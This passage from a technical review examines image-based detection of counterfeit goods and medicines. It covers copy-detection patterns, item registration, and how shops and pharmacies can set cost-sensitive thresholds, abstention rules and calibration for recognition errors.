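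Cypheme's own network gave no answer for 3.06% of 1,702 images and was right on 99.71% of the rest, leaving about 52 unanswered images and five errors. Another of the nine networks compared answered for every image and was right on 98.95%, making about 18 errors. Cypheme's network is therefore better only if avoiding 13 errors is worth referring 52 images to a human.

The high percentage could also hide a weakness in catching fakes. Garcia-Cotte and colleagues do not report how many of the test images showed fakes, or separate false positives (genuine items flagged as fake) from false negatives (fakes passed as genuine). If only 1% of the returned shirts had been fake, a program that labelled every shirt genuine would have scored 99%. They also picked the best of nine networks by its score on the test images, which tends to inflate the reported score.

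Garcia-Cotte and colleagues expect their system to outperform human experts, since some fakes fool even experts. This test cannot show that, because Lacoste's experts labelled the fakes. A fake that fooled them would probably be labelled genuine, and a network that caught it would be marked wrong. The researchers say this specific result is highly unlikely to generalise. It also concerns embroidered emblems, while most packages carry flat print.

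The evidence for an earlier company prototype is much weaker. For *SpotTheFake*, Şerban, Ilaş and Poruşniuc (2020) filmed two models of Louis Vuitton handbag and a good fake of each, then cut the films into thousands of still pictures. Their networks scored close to 100% on held-out pictures, but those pictures showed the same few bags, so a network could do well by recognising a scratch or a patch of leather on one of them. When the researchers tried the app, its scores were mostly above 90% but sometimes fell to 60–70%. They attribute the drops to lighting and to how they gathered their data.

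SpotTheFake also averages the scores for different details, so high scores elsewhere can hide a low score for the detail that matters, such as a badly made buckle. Averaging several views of a carton has the same problem. Şerban and colleagues report that a competitor, Entrupy, reached 98% accuracy with a special camera that magnifies the surface 200 to 300 times.

Bunjang, a South Korean resale company, reports far lower error rates, but it uses much more than a photo. In *Pittcon 2026* (2026), Buntz describes a process in which experts check about 154 points on an item. Staff then examine it with a digital microscope and X-ray fluorescence, which identifies the chemical elements in a material. The final decision comes from a model trained on earlier inspections.

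| Year | Inspections | Errors | Error rate that Bunjang states | Error rate from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 52,907 | 4 | 0.0076% | 0.0076% |
| 2025 | 87,579 | 4 | 0.0087% | 0.0046% |

The stated rate for 2025 would require nearly eight errors, so either the rate or one of the counts is wrong. Bunjang does not separate false positives from false negatives, and its research paper was still under revision after peer review in March 2026. Buntz does not report how the company learns of its errors. The count could easily miss false negatives, because a buyer with a convincing fake may never find out, while a seller whose genuine bag is rejected has a reason to complain.

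### Medicine packs compared with genuine ones

Newton and colleagues tested a simpler form of the genuine-only approach on medicine packs, with a person instead of a model comparing each pack with genuine samples. They used a hand lens, a microscope and ultraviolet light. Chemical tests then confirmed that all 195 packs they had judged fake contained little or no artesunate. One fake spelled "Tablet" as "Tabtle". Others differed in ways a buyer would hardly notice, such as thicker ink from silkscreen printing where the genuine maker used offset. The barcodes scanned correctly on all seven fakes they tried, so scanning did not help detect them.

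Ranieri and colleagues tested a handheld device, the CD-3, that lights a pack at chosen wavelengths from ultraviolet to infrared and shows it on a screen. The user compares the image with one of a genuine pack, looking for differences in colour, shading or fluorescence. Without knowing which packs were fake, the testers flagged 125 of 127 fakes and none of 76 genuine packs. The paper's text describes the two errors as genuine packs wrongly flagged, but its table and percentages show them as missed fakes. For one of the two, only an empty box was left to examine.

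This is stronger evidence than an accuracy figure alone, because it covers 14 kinds of fake packaging and separates the two types of error. However, the researchers included the device's developers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and every pack carried the same manufacturer's name. Every counterfeit also had some visible fault in its packaging, because packs counted as counterfeit if they had failed an earlier packaging inspection.

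Results were much worse in Ghana, where Batson, Bempong and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the effectiveness of the CD3+ tool*, tried a version of the device on 84 samples of other malaria medicines. According to *Field detection devices for screening the quality of medicines*, a systematic review, users identified every bad sample but passed only 53% of the good ones when they examined both package and tablets, and 64% when they examined the tablets alone. Some of the FDA scientists from the first test also took part in this one, so a stake in the device does not explain the poor result. Genuine packs may have varied more than the reference samples did. A model trained only on genuine packs would have the same difficulty if those packs all came from a single production run.

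### Copying a security pattern

Printed patterns allow a fairer comparison of designs, because researchers can make the fakes themselves and know what each one is. Manufacturers already use such patterns on medicine. Healthcare Packaging describes one, BitSecure, that covers a few square millimetres and works with a smartphone, and reports the vendor's claim that copies lose measurable detail.

Office copiers are a weak test of that claim. *Clonability of anti-counterfeiting printable graphical codes* (2019) had already reported that machine learning could produce accurate copies in some cases, in tests on codes from four printers. In *Machine learning attack on copy detection patterns*, Chaban, Taran and colleagues (2021) studied a counterfeiter who has the same industrial printers as the genuine maker.

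1. The counterfeiter scans a genuine pattern at high resolution.
2. A neural network, trained on pairs of templates and prints, estimates which cells were black in the original template.
3. The counterfeiter prints the estimate on a fresh package.

The patterns had 228 by 228 cells. In patterns where half the cells were black, simple thresholding misread 18–20% of all cells, while the network misread 6–8%, or roughly 3,000 to 4,000 cells. The researchers then tested two kinds of detector, each of which compares a scan with the digital template in four ways. The table shows results for originals and fakes from the printer each detector was trained on.

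| Printer | Detector | Genuine patterns rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP Indigo 5500 | Genuine-only | 10.91% | 26.39% |
| HP Indigo 5500 | Genuine-or-fake | 2.87% | 2.25% |
| HP Indigo 7600 | Genuine-only | 9.92% | 0.00% |
| HP Indigo 7600 | Genuine-or-fake | 0.20% | 0.22% |

The classifier trained on fakes was better overall, as expected when the test fakes come from the same process as the training fakes. Together with Taran and colleagues' results, this suggests that training on fakes helps a great deal until better fakes appear.

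Both designs failed when the printer changed. The genuine-only detector trained on one printer rejected at least 99.7% of genuine patterns from the other. A genuine-or-fake classifier trained on the 7600 printer accepted 80–90% of the 5500's fakes. A manufacturer would therefore have to retrain either design before moving production to another printer.

Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns*, authenticate a printed pattern by recognising the printer. They add random noise to the digital template and have a network predict that noise. The network also receives a scan of the printed pattern and a sentence describing how it might have been printed, such as an original from the 5500 or a copy of one made on the 7600. The software tries six such sentences and selects the one that gives the best prediction of the noise. It rejects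 the pattern if that sentence does not describe the expected printer.

The network rejected 4.2% of genuine patterns and accepted 0.5% of fakes, an average error of 2.3%. (The paper's main table appears to have swapped the two rates.) Simply comparing patterns with the template gave an average error of 27–29%. Five years earlier, Chaban and colleagues' classifiers averaged 2.6% for one printer and 0.2% for the other on the same collection, though the tests were not identical, so the error rates are not directly comparable. The newer method's clearest advantage is that a single model handles both printers.

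Atoki and colleagues also report that their network rejected every fake of two kinds that were not in its training data. These fakes combined the two printers in a new order, for instance an original from the 5500 copied on the 7600. The training data did include both printers and the copying method, so this is only a small step towards an open-set test. The researchers assume that every candidate printer, including the counterfeiters', is known in advance.

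### Registering each item

Item matching uses the fact that two patterns printed from the same template are never quite identical, because ink spreads differently each time. *Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns via Cross-Camera Dual-Synthetic Referencing* (Oleksiyuk, Chaban and Voloshynovskiy, 2026) describes a method that photographs every pattern once after printing and stores the picture. When someone later photographs the package with a phone to check it, a network combines the stored picture with the digital template to predict how that print should look through the phone's camera. The software then compares the prediction with the new photo.

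If $X$ is the new photo, $T$ the template and $E$ the stored picture, the information that the two references together carry about the photo is

$$I(X; T, E) = I(X; T) + I(X; E \mid T)$$

The last term is what the stored picture adds once the template is known. It covers the chance variations in a single print, which the template cannot contain.

Oleksiyuk and colleagues tested this on fakes made by the machine-learning attack, without using any fakes in training. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen genuine pattern matches its reference better than a randomly chosen fake does. Guessing gives 0.5. The ranges cover three similarity measures.

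| Reference | iPhone XS | iPhone 15 Pro Max |
|---|---|---|
| Digital template | 0.50–0.60 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Template, adapted to the phone's camera | 0.74–0.83 | 0.63–0.82 |
| Stored picture from the other phone | 0.92–0.94 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Template and stored picture combined | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Each score comes from a block of about 21 by 21 cells, less than 1% of the pattern. With 9% of the pattern, the AUC rose to about 0.999, so the method can work even when glare or damage hides most of the pattern. A brand owner still has to choose a threshold, and an AUC of 0.99 does not mean 99% of the decisions will be right.

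A package may not need a printed pattern to be authenticated. *Identity Document and banknote security forensics* (2019), a survey, describes a way to turn the arrangement of tangled wood fibres in paper into a fingerprint. The fingerprint remained recognisable after people had crumpled the sheet, scribbled on it or soaked it. Alitheon claims that its software can do something similar for many kinds of object with an ordinary phone camera, but The Ritz Herald's profile of the company gives no error rates.

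The main drawback is that someone has to photograph every item before it leaves the factory, and the method leaves out products already in shops. Registration helps with some of the hard cases. The 2,000 extra cartons would fail the check, as long as the dishonest factory does not also control the register. A register that records sales could show that a pharmacy is about to dispense a bottle that a patient has already bought. But a refilled genuine bottle would pass, because it is the same bottle that left the factory.

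### Can a photo prove authenticity?

There is a simple argument that it cannot.

1. A phone camera records details only down to a certain size.
2. A counterfeiter can buy a genuine package and measure it more finely than the phone does.
3. With good enough equipment, the counterfeiter can reproduce everything that the phone records.
4. The phone then takes the same photo of the fake as of the genuine package.
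5. Software that sees only the photo must give both the same answer.

The second step matches what Chaban and colleagues did when they scanned patterns at 6,400 pixels per inch to make fakes and at 2,400 to check them. The third is open to dispute, because a detail is easier to measure than to print. A scanner can record that ink has run slightly to the left of one cell, but the counterfeiter's ink will run in a different, random way.

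How much this helps depends on what the software compares. If it uses only the template, it must tolerate random flaws in a fake, because every genuine print has them too. It then detects the fake mainly from the 6–8% of cells that the counterfeiter got wrong, and better networks could reduce that share. With a perfect template and the right printer, the fakes would be like the extra cartons from the real factory. Item matching prevents this because the counterfeiter has to reproduce one particular set of flaws, while the factory can accept whatever flaws its printer produces. None of these experiments shows a way to reproduce a given set, although the obstacle is current printing technology rather than a physical limit.

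Even a perfect copy of one registered carton would have limited use. If a counterfeiter used it for 10,000 packages, the register would receive repeated checks of the same carton from different towns.

Weaker checks can also make counterfeiting more expensive, because each extra feature adds to the cost of producing a fake, but a fake only has to be good enough for the inspection it will face. Ranieri and colleagues expect better checks to cut counterfeiters' profits, but warn that the remaining fakes may be harder to detect. They therefore keep the differences that reveal a fake secret. A public app lacks this protection, because a counterfeiter can photograph trial fakes until the app accepts one.

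A photo is therefore better treated as evidence of a certain strength than as proof. When a package passes a check, the odds that it is genuine rise by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{genuine})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{fake})}$$

If 95% of genuine packages and 5% of fakes pass a check, passing makes the odds that a package is genuine 19 times as high. If fakes improve and 76% of them pass, passing raises those odds by a factor of only 1.25. The final odds also depend on how common fakes are, which is why a search for rare fakes produces many false alarms. A failed check can be much stronger evidence than a passed one. The misspelling "Tabtle" almost proves that a package is fake, while a correctly spelled "Tablet" is weak evidence that it is genuine.

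A picture of a package cannot show whether its contents are genuine. *Innovative method for rapid detection of falsified COVID-19 vaccines through unopened vials* describes a handheld device that shines a laser through the glass and analyses the scattered light. The device distinguished genuine vaccines from stand-ins for fakes that authorities had intercepted, and even from a sucrose solution, although sucrose is a major ingredient of the vaccines.

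## Deciding when to act on an uncertain answer

A classifier might estimate that a package is 30% likely to be fake, but a shop or customs office still has to decide what to do about it. A customs officer might open a box at 30%, while a shop should not accuse a customer of swapping a barcode at the same probability. The right action depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

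### A cost for each mistake

Suppose a system can either raise an alarm about an item or let it pass. If correct decisions cost nothing, the costs are:

| | Item is genuine | Item is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm | $C_{FP}$ (false positive) | 0 |
| Let it pass | 0 | $C_{FN}$ (false negative) |

If $p$ is the probability that the item is fake, an alarm costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average, and letting the item pass costs $p\,C_{FN}$. The alarm is cheaper when $(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$, which rearranges to

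$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. The table uses zeros for convenience, because only the difference in cost between the two actions affects the decision. If seizing a counterfeit costs 2 in paperwork and missing it costs 12, entering 0 and 10 leads to the same decisions.

Two invented cases show how much the threshold can vary. Suppose a till can stop customers who seem to have swapped a barcode, and stopping an honest customer does 10 times as much harm as missing a swap. The till should then act only when the probability of a swap is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Now suppose a pharmacy camera checks for the wrong medicine, and a missed error does 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, which only requires a pharmacist to take a second look. The camera should then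 raise an alarm when the probability of an error is above 1/10,001, or about 0.0001.

If there is a 30% chance that the product is the wrong one, the till should let the customer go, but the pharmacist should look again, even though the medicine is probably right. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) gives a similar example from banking, where it can make sense to decline a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

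With more than two products or actions, the system calculates the average cost of each action $a$ over the possible products $y$ and takes the cheapest:

$$\text{expected cost}(a) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, C(a, y)$$

### When to ask for another check

One possible action is abstention, which means declining to answer and passing the case to another check. Suppose a review costs 1 and always finds the right product, while a wrong answer costs 20. If the likeliest product has probability $p$, answering costs $20(1-p)$ on average. That is less than 1 only when $p$ is above 0.95. This is Chow's rule, which in general form is to answer only if

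$$\max_y P(y \mid x) > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

If a hand covers the flavour strip in a photo and leaves a 70% probability that the product is carton A, the expected loss would be 6 for answering and 1 for sending the photo to review. The review has to bring in new evidence, such as a barcode scan.

With only two possible products, the likelier one has at most a 50% chance of being wrong, so a review that costs more than half as much as an error is never worthwhile.

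Abstention also changes the decision at the till. If an assistant can discreetly check the basket at a cost of 1, letting the customer pass has the lowest expected cost when $5p < 1$, or when $p$ is below 20%. Stopping the customer has the lowest expected cost when $50(1-p) < 1$, or when $p$ is above 98%. Between those figures, the assistant should check the basket, so a wide range replaces the single threshold of 0.91.

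Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities mainly near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.80, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

### Error against share answered

A shop choosing a threshold needs to know how many cases it must review and how many errors will remain. A risk-coverage curve shows this by plotting the error rate among answered cases against the share of cases answered. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports one for a small network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with the most confident cases answered first. The last column uses invented costs of 1 per review and 20 per error.

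| Share answered | Errors | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% | 5,160 |
| 70% | 43 | 0.61% | 3,860 |
| 80% | 98 | 1.23% | 3,960 |
| 90% | 283 | 3.14% | 6,660 |
| 100% | 708 | 7.08% | 14,160 |

Reviewing the least certain tenth of the pictures removes 425 of the 708 errors, or 60%. Answering 70% of the pictures and reviewing the rest is the cheapest of these five options. Going from 70% to 80% adds 1,000 answers, of which 55 are wrong. That 5.5% error rate is just above the 5% at which a review breaks even.

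*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with a perfect ranking, which would accept every correct answer before any wrong one. With a perfect ranking, Gogulapati's network would make no errors until it had answered 92.92% of the cases, but with its real ranking it had already made 283 errors by the time it had answered 90%. Better confidence scores could close some of that gap, but for look-alikes, part of it comes from photos that don't show enough to tell the products apart.

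A threshold may work on a few hundred test photos by luck. Gogulapati used 1,000 separate pictures to find a threshold that would keep the error rate below 5%. The chosen threshold accepted 845 of them with 15 errors, a rate of 1.8%. The upper bound on the true error rate was higher, at 4.04%, because it allowed for chance and for the 315 rules considered. The threshold accepted 84.8% of the 10,000 test pictures, with an error rate of 2.06%. Choosing the threshold with only 250 pictures reduced the share accepted to 70.8%. These figures come from a single training run, and the bound holds only if later photos come from the same source.

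### Returning several possible products

A system can also return a short list of products instead of one product or none. Conformal prediction chooses the length of the list so that it contains the right product with a stated frequency. For example, a shop that wants the list to contain the right product at least 90% of the time could calibrate the method with 99 labelled photos that it did not use for training.

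1. For each of the 99 photos, the software records the probability that the classifier gave to the right product.
2. It sorts these from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as the cutoff. Suppose this is 0.25.
3. For a new photo, it returns every product with a probability of at least 0.25.

If a new photo scores 0.55 for carton A, 0.40 for carton B and 0.05 for beans, the list contains A and B, and the till can prompt the customer to choose. If A scores 0.97, the list contains only A.

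The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new photo comes from the same source as the 99, the probability the classifier gives its correct product is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It reaches the cutoff in 90 of them. With $n$ photos and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the cutoff is at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate, although poor ones produce longer lists.

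The 90% is an average over all photos, so the lists could contain the right product almost every time for popular soups but rarely for an unusual flavour. The shop could calculate a separate cutoff for each product, but it would need enough labelled photos of each one.

The guarantee can also fail when conditions change. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports tests on recognising human actions with new camera angles, people or sensors. The share of lists containing the right action fell overall, and nearly to zero for the worst-affected action. Separate cutoffs helped the weakest actions but did not keep all of them near the target. A product missing from the catalogue cannot appear on the list, whatever the cutoff.

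### Whether 95% means 95%

The cost thresholds assume that the classifier's number is a real probability. A classifier is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence suggests, so that 90% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.90 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

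$n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total. Suppose a classifier classifies 60 photos with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 54 right (90%), and classifies another 40 with a confidence of 0.60 and gets 24 right (60%). Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.03. According to *V-ECE* (2026), this measure tends to overestimate the true error and requires choosing the number of bins.

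Modern networks are often overconfident. On 1,000 ordinary pictures, Gogulapati's network averaged 98.1% confidence but was right only 92.4% of the time. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a number $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the earlier shares of 84%, 11% and 4% for carton A, carton B and a tin of beans become 63%, 23% and 14%. Developers choose $T$ to fit a set of labelled photos.

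Temperature scaling never changes which product ranks first. Rabanser and Papernot show that this kind of rescaling also does little to change which cases a system refuses, because it mostly preserves their order by confidence. Rescaling will therefore hardly help a shop that always reviews the least certain 20% of photos, but it can greatly change how many photos are answered if the shop follows Chow's rule and answers only when confidence is above 0.95.

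A developer who doubts the probabilities can instead try many thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm. In *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia*, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.97 when a false alarm is treated as 30 times as bad as a miss. Above that ratio, the best threshold in practice was 1, so the model hardly ever raised an alarm. Even its highest scores were evidently not reliable enough to justify raising one.

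### Confidence when part of the package is covered

A classifier can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on covered packages. In the earlier example, a hand covers the flavour strip in 40% of photos and an ideal guesser is right 88% of the time. A classifier that made the same choices but reported 0.88 for every photo would have a calibration error of zero, yet it would be right in 100% of photos with the strip visible and 70% of those with it covered. Under a rule to answer above 0.85, it would answer for every photo, including those with the strip covered. A shop should therefore measure calibration on covered packages separately.

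Most of the evidence on covered objects comes from outside retail, but it suggests overconfidence. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found some of the strongest models for labelling satellite images overconfident in areas under cloud. In *CAPTURe* (2025), the vision-language model Qwen2VL could be overconfident when counting partly hidden objects. The study by He, in which a detector's confidence stayed level as the target disappeared in simulated grocery scenes, also examined real video. When an object's visible area dropped below 30% of its usual size, the detector still reported it in 99% of frames, and 94% of those detections missed the object. These figures reflect failures to find the right object as well as misplaced confidence, so they do not measure calibration alone.

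In the largest of these studies, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on changed pictures, such as those from different hospitals, scanners or regions. Adding unrelated photos of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary photos, improved calibration on the changed pictures. This often made calibration worse on the original kind of picture, and it did not help when they combined several models. Models that started from general-purpose networks were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. None of the eight tasks tested occlusion, but the results suggest that a shop should not rely on clean catalogue images alone to set $T$.

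### Confidence on unknown products

A classifier can match a product missing from its list to a listed one with a softmax share near 100%. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) measured this on three collections of plankton pictures. Classifiers gave more than 0.90 confidence to 28.0%, 50.4% and 38.5% of the pictures of unknown kinds. Each unknown kind was mostly mistaken for one or a few known kinds. In a shop, sales of an unlisted flavour would inflate the sales figures for its nearest look-alike.

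A better network does not necessarily stop a system from confidently accepting an unknown item as a known one. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) tested classifiers on aircraft models, half of which were missing from the classifier's list. Replacing an older network with DINOv2 raised accuracy on known aircraft from 10.1% to 49.5%. But among unknown aircraft with a confidence of at least 0.90, the share accepted as known also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%. The two systems may not have been equally strict, so this is weak evidence that better networks make the problem worse, but it shows that the problem remains. Their own method cut the share to 7.1% but also refused 69.8% of the known aircraft, which is far too many for use at a till.

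Catalogue matching has a similar difficulty. Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, used 1,691 photographs of 306 bronze dwarf statues in Wrocław, many of them nearly identical. He simulated an unknown statue by removing all its pictures from the catalogue, then compared two rules for accepting a match. One requires high similarity to the best match, and the other requires a large margin in similarity between the best and second-best statues. The table shows the share of photos of unknown statues that each rule accepted when its threshold accepted 90% of photos of known ones.

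| Network | Similarity to best match | Margin over second best |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.4% | 59.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| DINOv2 | 38.3% | 19.6% |
| DINOv3 | 21.6% | 7.7% |

The margin worked better for all four networks, probably because an unknown statue often resembles several known ones about equally. The margin would also correctly reject a photo in which a hand hides the difference between cartons A and B. But if B were not in the catalogue and A were the only similar soup listed, it would still accept a carton of B as A.

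### Why most alarms about rare fakes are false

Suppose a detector catches 99% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine goods, and one item in 1,000 is fake. Among 100,000 items there are 100 fakes, of which it catches 99. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 genuine items. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are right:

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 9\%$$

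If half of the items were fake, as in the artesunate samples that Newton and colleagues examined, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be right, only because the base rate is higher.

Whether to act on an alarm that has a 9% chance of being right depends on how much harm acting wrongly would do compared with failing to act. That chance is far below the 90.9% needed to stop a customer at the till, but far above the 0.01% needed for a pharmacist to take a second look. If the item also failed a second check with the same error rates, the probability would rise to 90.8%, still just short of the threshold for stopping a customer. This assumes the two checks make independent mistakes. A second camera would add much less if both cameras mistook a new print run for a fake.

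The same arithmetic applies to a classifier's confidence. A model trained on equal numbers of genuine and fake packages may be perfectly calibrated on that mixture, where a reported 99% chance that a package is fake means odds of 99 to 1. In a warehouse where one package in 1,000 is fake, the prior odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds are 99 to 999, which is again a 9% chance that the package is fake.

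This correction works if nothing but the share of fakes has changed, and it usually changes how many cases the system can answer. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes a test on requests to a virtual assistant, with a threshold set when 6.25% of requests were outside its abilities. When that share rose to 30%, only 75.3% of the accepted answers were right. Adjusting for the exact new share restored this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. If the fakes themselves improve, knowing their share is not enough, and the system needs new labelled examples.

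### Is 50% accuracy enough to run unattended?

Maminta and Atienza propose 50% accuracy as the minimum for autonomous retail systems. They reason that a model below this level produces more false charges than correct results. They consider errors rare enough to tolerate at 80%, when the model gives four right answers for every wrong one.

Counting errors against successes assumes particular costs. Let $b$ be what a right answer saves compared with calling a cashier, and $c$ what a wrong answer costs compared with calling one. If the system answers every photo, it is worth running unattended only when its accuracy is above

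$$\frac{c}{b + c}$$

The minimum is 50% only if a wrong charge costs as much as a right one saves. The 80% level applies when a wrong charge costs four times that much. If calling a cashier costs 1 and an error costs 20, then $b$ is 1 and $c$ is 19, so the minimum is 95%. The best model in the grocery test was 77.0% accurate, so acting on all its answers for 1,000 photos would lead to 230 errors and cost 4,600. Sending all 1,000 photos to a cashier would cost 1,000.

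The minimum can also be lower than 50%. If a shopping-list app saves four seconds of typing with each right suggestion and wastes one second with each wrong one, 20% accuracy is enough to break even. Maminta and Atienza allow for a different threshold where errors are easier to correct. At a till, though, the minimum is probably higher, since a wrong charge may lead to a complaint and a refund, while a right one saves only a few seconds of a cashier's time.

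Overall accuracy is also the wrong way to judge a system that can abstain. A model with 40% overall accuracy could run unattended on the fifth of photos it is most confident about if it got 99% of them right, while a cashier handled the rest.

### Harms to different people

Some people will object to putting all of these harms on one scale, because they fall on different people. Wrongly stopping a customer at a till embarrasses the customer, while a missed theft costs the shop money. A fake medicine harms a patient who had no part in choosing the threshold. Saving the shop money does not compensate the embarrassed customer, so it may seem wrong to let one offset the other.

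Refusing to compare the harms does not avoid the problem, because any threshold $t$ for raising an alarm implies a ratio between them:

$$\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}} = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A shop that stops customers only when the estimated probability of theft is above 0.99 acts as if a false accusation were 99 times as bad as a missed theft. With a threshold of 0.50, it acts as if they were equally bad. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that simply counting errors also treats both kinds as equal. If the shop writes down how bad it considers each error, other people can at least see the ratio and dispute it.

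The ratio often need not be precise. If people disagree about whether a false accusation is 4 or 20 times as bad as a missed theft, the threshold for accusing a customer lies between an 80% and a 95% probability of theft. A customer at 30% would not be accused on either view. The disagreement matters only for customers between 80% and 95%, who are good candidates for a discreet check.

However, this reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a low total cost can still fall unfairly on a few people, such as those who regularly buy a product that the camera mistakes for a more expensive one. The shop could first set a limit, for example that the till may wrongly stop no more than one in 10,000 honest customers, both overall and among buyers of any single product, and then choose the threshold with the lowest total cost within that limit. The limit still implies some trade-off between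 accusations and thefts, but it protects customers in a way that a cost table does not, because a rise in the value of stolen goods would not justify exceeding it.

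## What a mistake costs in different applications

How much a recognition error matters depends on who bears it, whether anyone can undo it, how common the target is, and what checks the system's answer goes through before anyone acts on it. Mistaking a carton of tomato soup for tomato and basil makes a shop's stock record wrong by one carton, but mistaking a 100 mg tablet for a 10 mg one may lead a patient to swallow ten times the intended dose.

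The cost rules so far assumed that a second check always finds the truth, but real checks fail in two ways. A reviewer may dismiss a real problem, or a false alarm may get past the review and lead to drastic action. Call the chances of these failures $m$ and $e$. If $p$ is the probability that the problem is real, raising an alarm is worthwhile when

$$p\,(1-m)\,C_{\text{miss}} > C_{\text{review}} + (1-p)\,e\,C_{\text{action}}$$

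The left side is the harm the alarm prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the harm from false alarms the review fails to catch.

Suppose an alarm has a 1% chance of indicating a real problem, a review costs 1 and a missed problem costs 1,000. With a perfect review, the alarm prevents 10 units of harm on average and costs 1. Now suppose one false alarm in 100 gets past the review and leads to an action that costs 5,000. The expected cost of the alarm rises to 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 5,000 = 50.5, so it does more harm than good, even though the classifier is as accurate as before.

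### Shops

Two flavours of soup usually sell at the same price, so a till that confuses them charges the right amount. If the prices differ, an overcharge costs the customer money and an undercharge costs the shop. Customers who check their receipts may report an overcharge and get a refund, but few will report an undercharge, so a shop that measures its till's accuracy by complaints will miss most undercharges. To find both kinds of error, the shop has to compare a random sample of baskets with their receipts.

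A camera can also look for products that a customer didn't scan, or that carry another product's barcode. Even a real mismatch doesn't show whether the customer intended it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 baskets contain a mismatch, and 20 of those are deliberate. A camera that finds 90% of mismatches and flags 1% of the other baskets would raise 189 alarms.

| Basket | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate mismatch | 20 | 18 |
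| Honest mistake | 80 | 72 |
| No mismatch | 9,900 | 99 |

If staff treated every alarm as theft, they would wrongly accuse 171 customers. Even with no false alarms, they would accuse 72 people who had made an honest mistake. An on-screen prompt to check an item suits all 189 cases. It takes an honest customer a few seconds, and in this example most of the items it recovers come from honest mistakes. An accusation in front of a queue is much harder to undo than a wrong charge, so a shop first needs evidence of intent, which a product classifier cannot provide.

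A wrong shelf or stock count seems less serious, because it harms no individual customer and the next count can correct it. Random errors also partly cancel out, but errors from confusing look-alikes do so less because they mostly go in one direction. In the earlier example, customers bought 30 cartons of B but the system recorded only 18, because it counted every carton with a hidden flavour strip as A.

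Suppose a shop starts with 30 cartons of product B, sells its whole stock each week, and reorders only the number of sales the system recorded. In the first week the system records 18 sales, so it shows 12 cartons still on the shelf and the shop orders 18. The shop sells all 18 the next week, but the system records only about 11. Over four weeks, the real stock each Monday falls from 30 to 18, 11 and then 6, while the computer still shows 30. Customers who want B cannot find it, and the falling sales make it look as if nobody wants it. Occasionally counting the shelf by hand would expose the error with little effort.

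### Medicines

The wrong medicine can cause harm that a patient may be unable to undo. Medication errors cost $42 billion a year, according to a World Health Organization estimate cited by You and Lin. That figure includes errors other than mixed-up packages, such as a doctor prescribing the wrong drug, so a camera at the dispensing counter could prevent only part of the cost.

The harm also depends on the direction of the mistake. In the Taiwanese test of blister packs, the software mistook Ritalin, a stimulant, for ambroxol, a cough medicine. A patient given ambroxol instead of Ritalin misses some treatment, while a patient given Ritalin instead of ambroxol takes a stimulant that nobody prescribed. When two strengths of one drug differ tenfold, one mistake gives a tenth of the dose and the opposite mistake gives ten times as much. The pharmacy should therefore give each pair of drugs two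 penalties, one for each direction, instead of using a single penalty for "wrong medicine".

A pharmacy camera normally double-checks the pharmacist's choice. It identifies the chosen package, and software compares the result with the prescription. Suppose a pharmacy dispenses 1,000 packages a day, one of them wrong, and the camera has the 99.39% accuracy that You and Lin's system reached on 108 medicines. The check would flag about six correct packages a day. A wrong package would go undetected only if the camera misidentified it as the prescribed drug, which would be very unlikely if people mixed up packages at random.

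People and cameras both tend to mix up packages that look alike. Lanoxin, a heart medicine, and prochlorperazine, a nausea medicine, are one of the pairs that You and Lin list as easy to confuse. Their first network failed to recognise prochlorperazine in about half of the test pictures. If a pharmacist had put prochlorperazine in a Lanoxin patient's bag, and the network had answered "Lanoxin" every time it failed, the check would have passed about half of these swaps. The second network did much better on this group, but a pharmacy should still test its camera on the mistakes its staff make.

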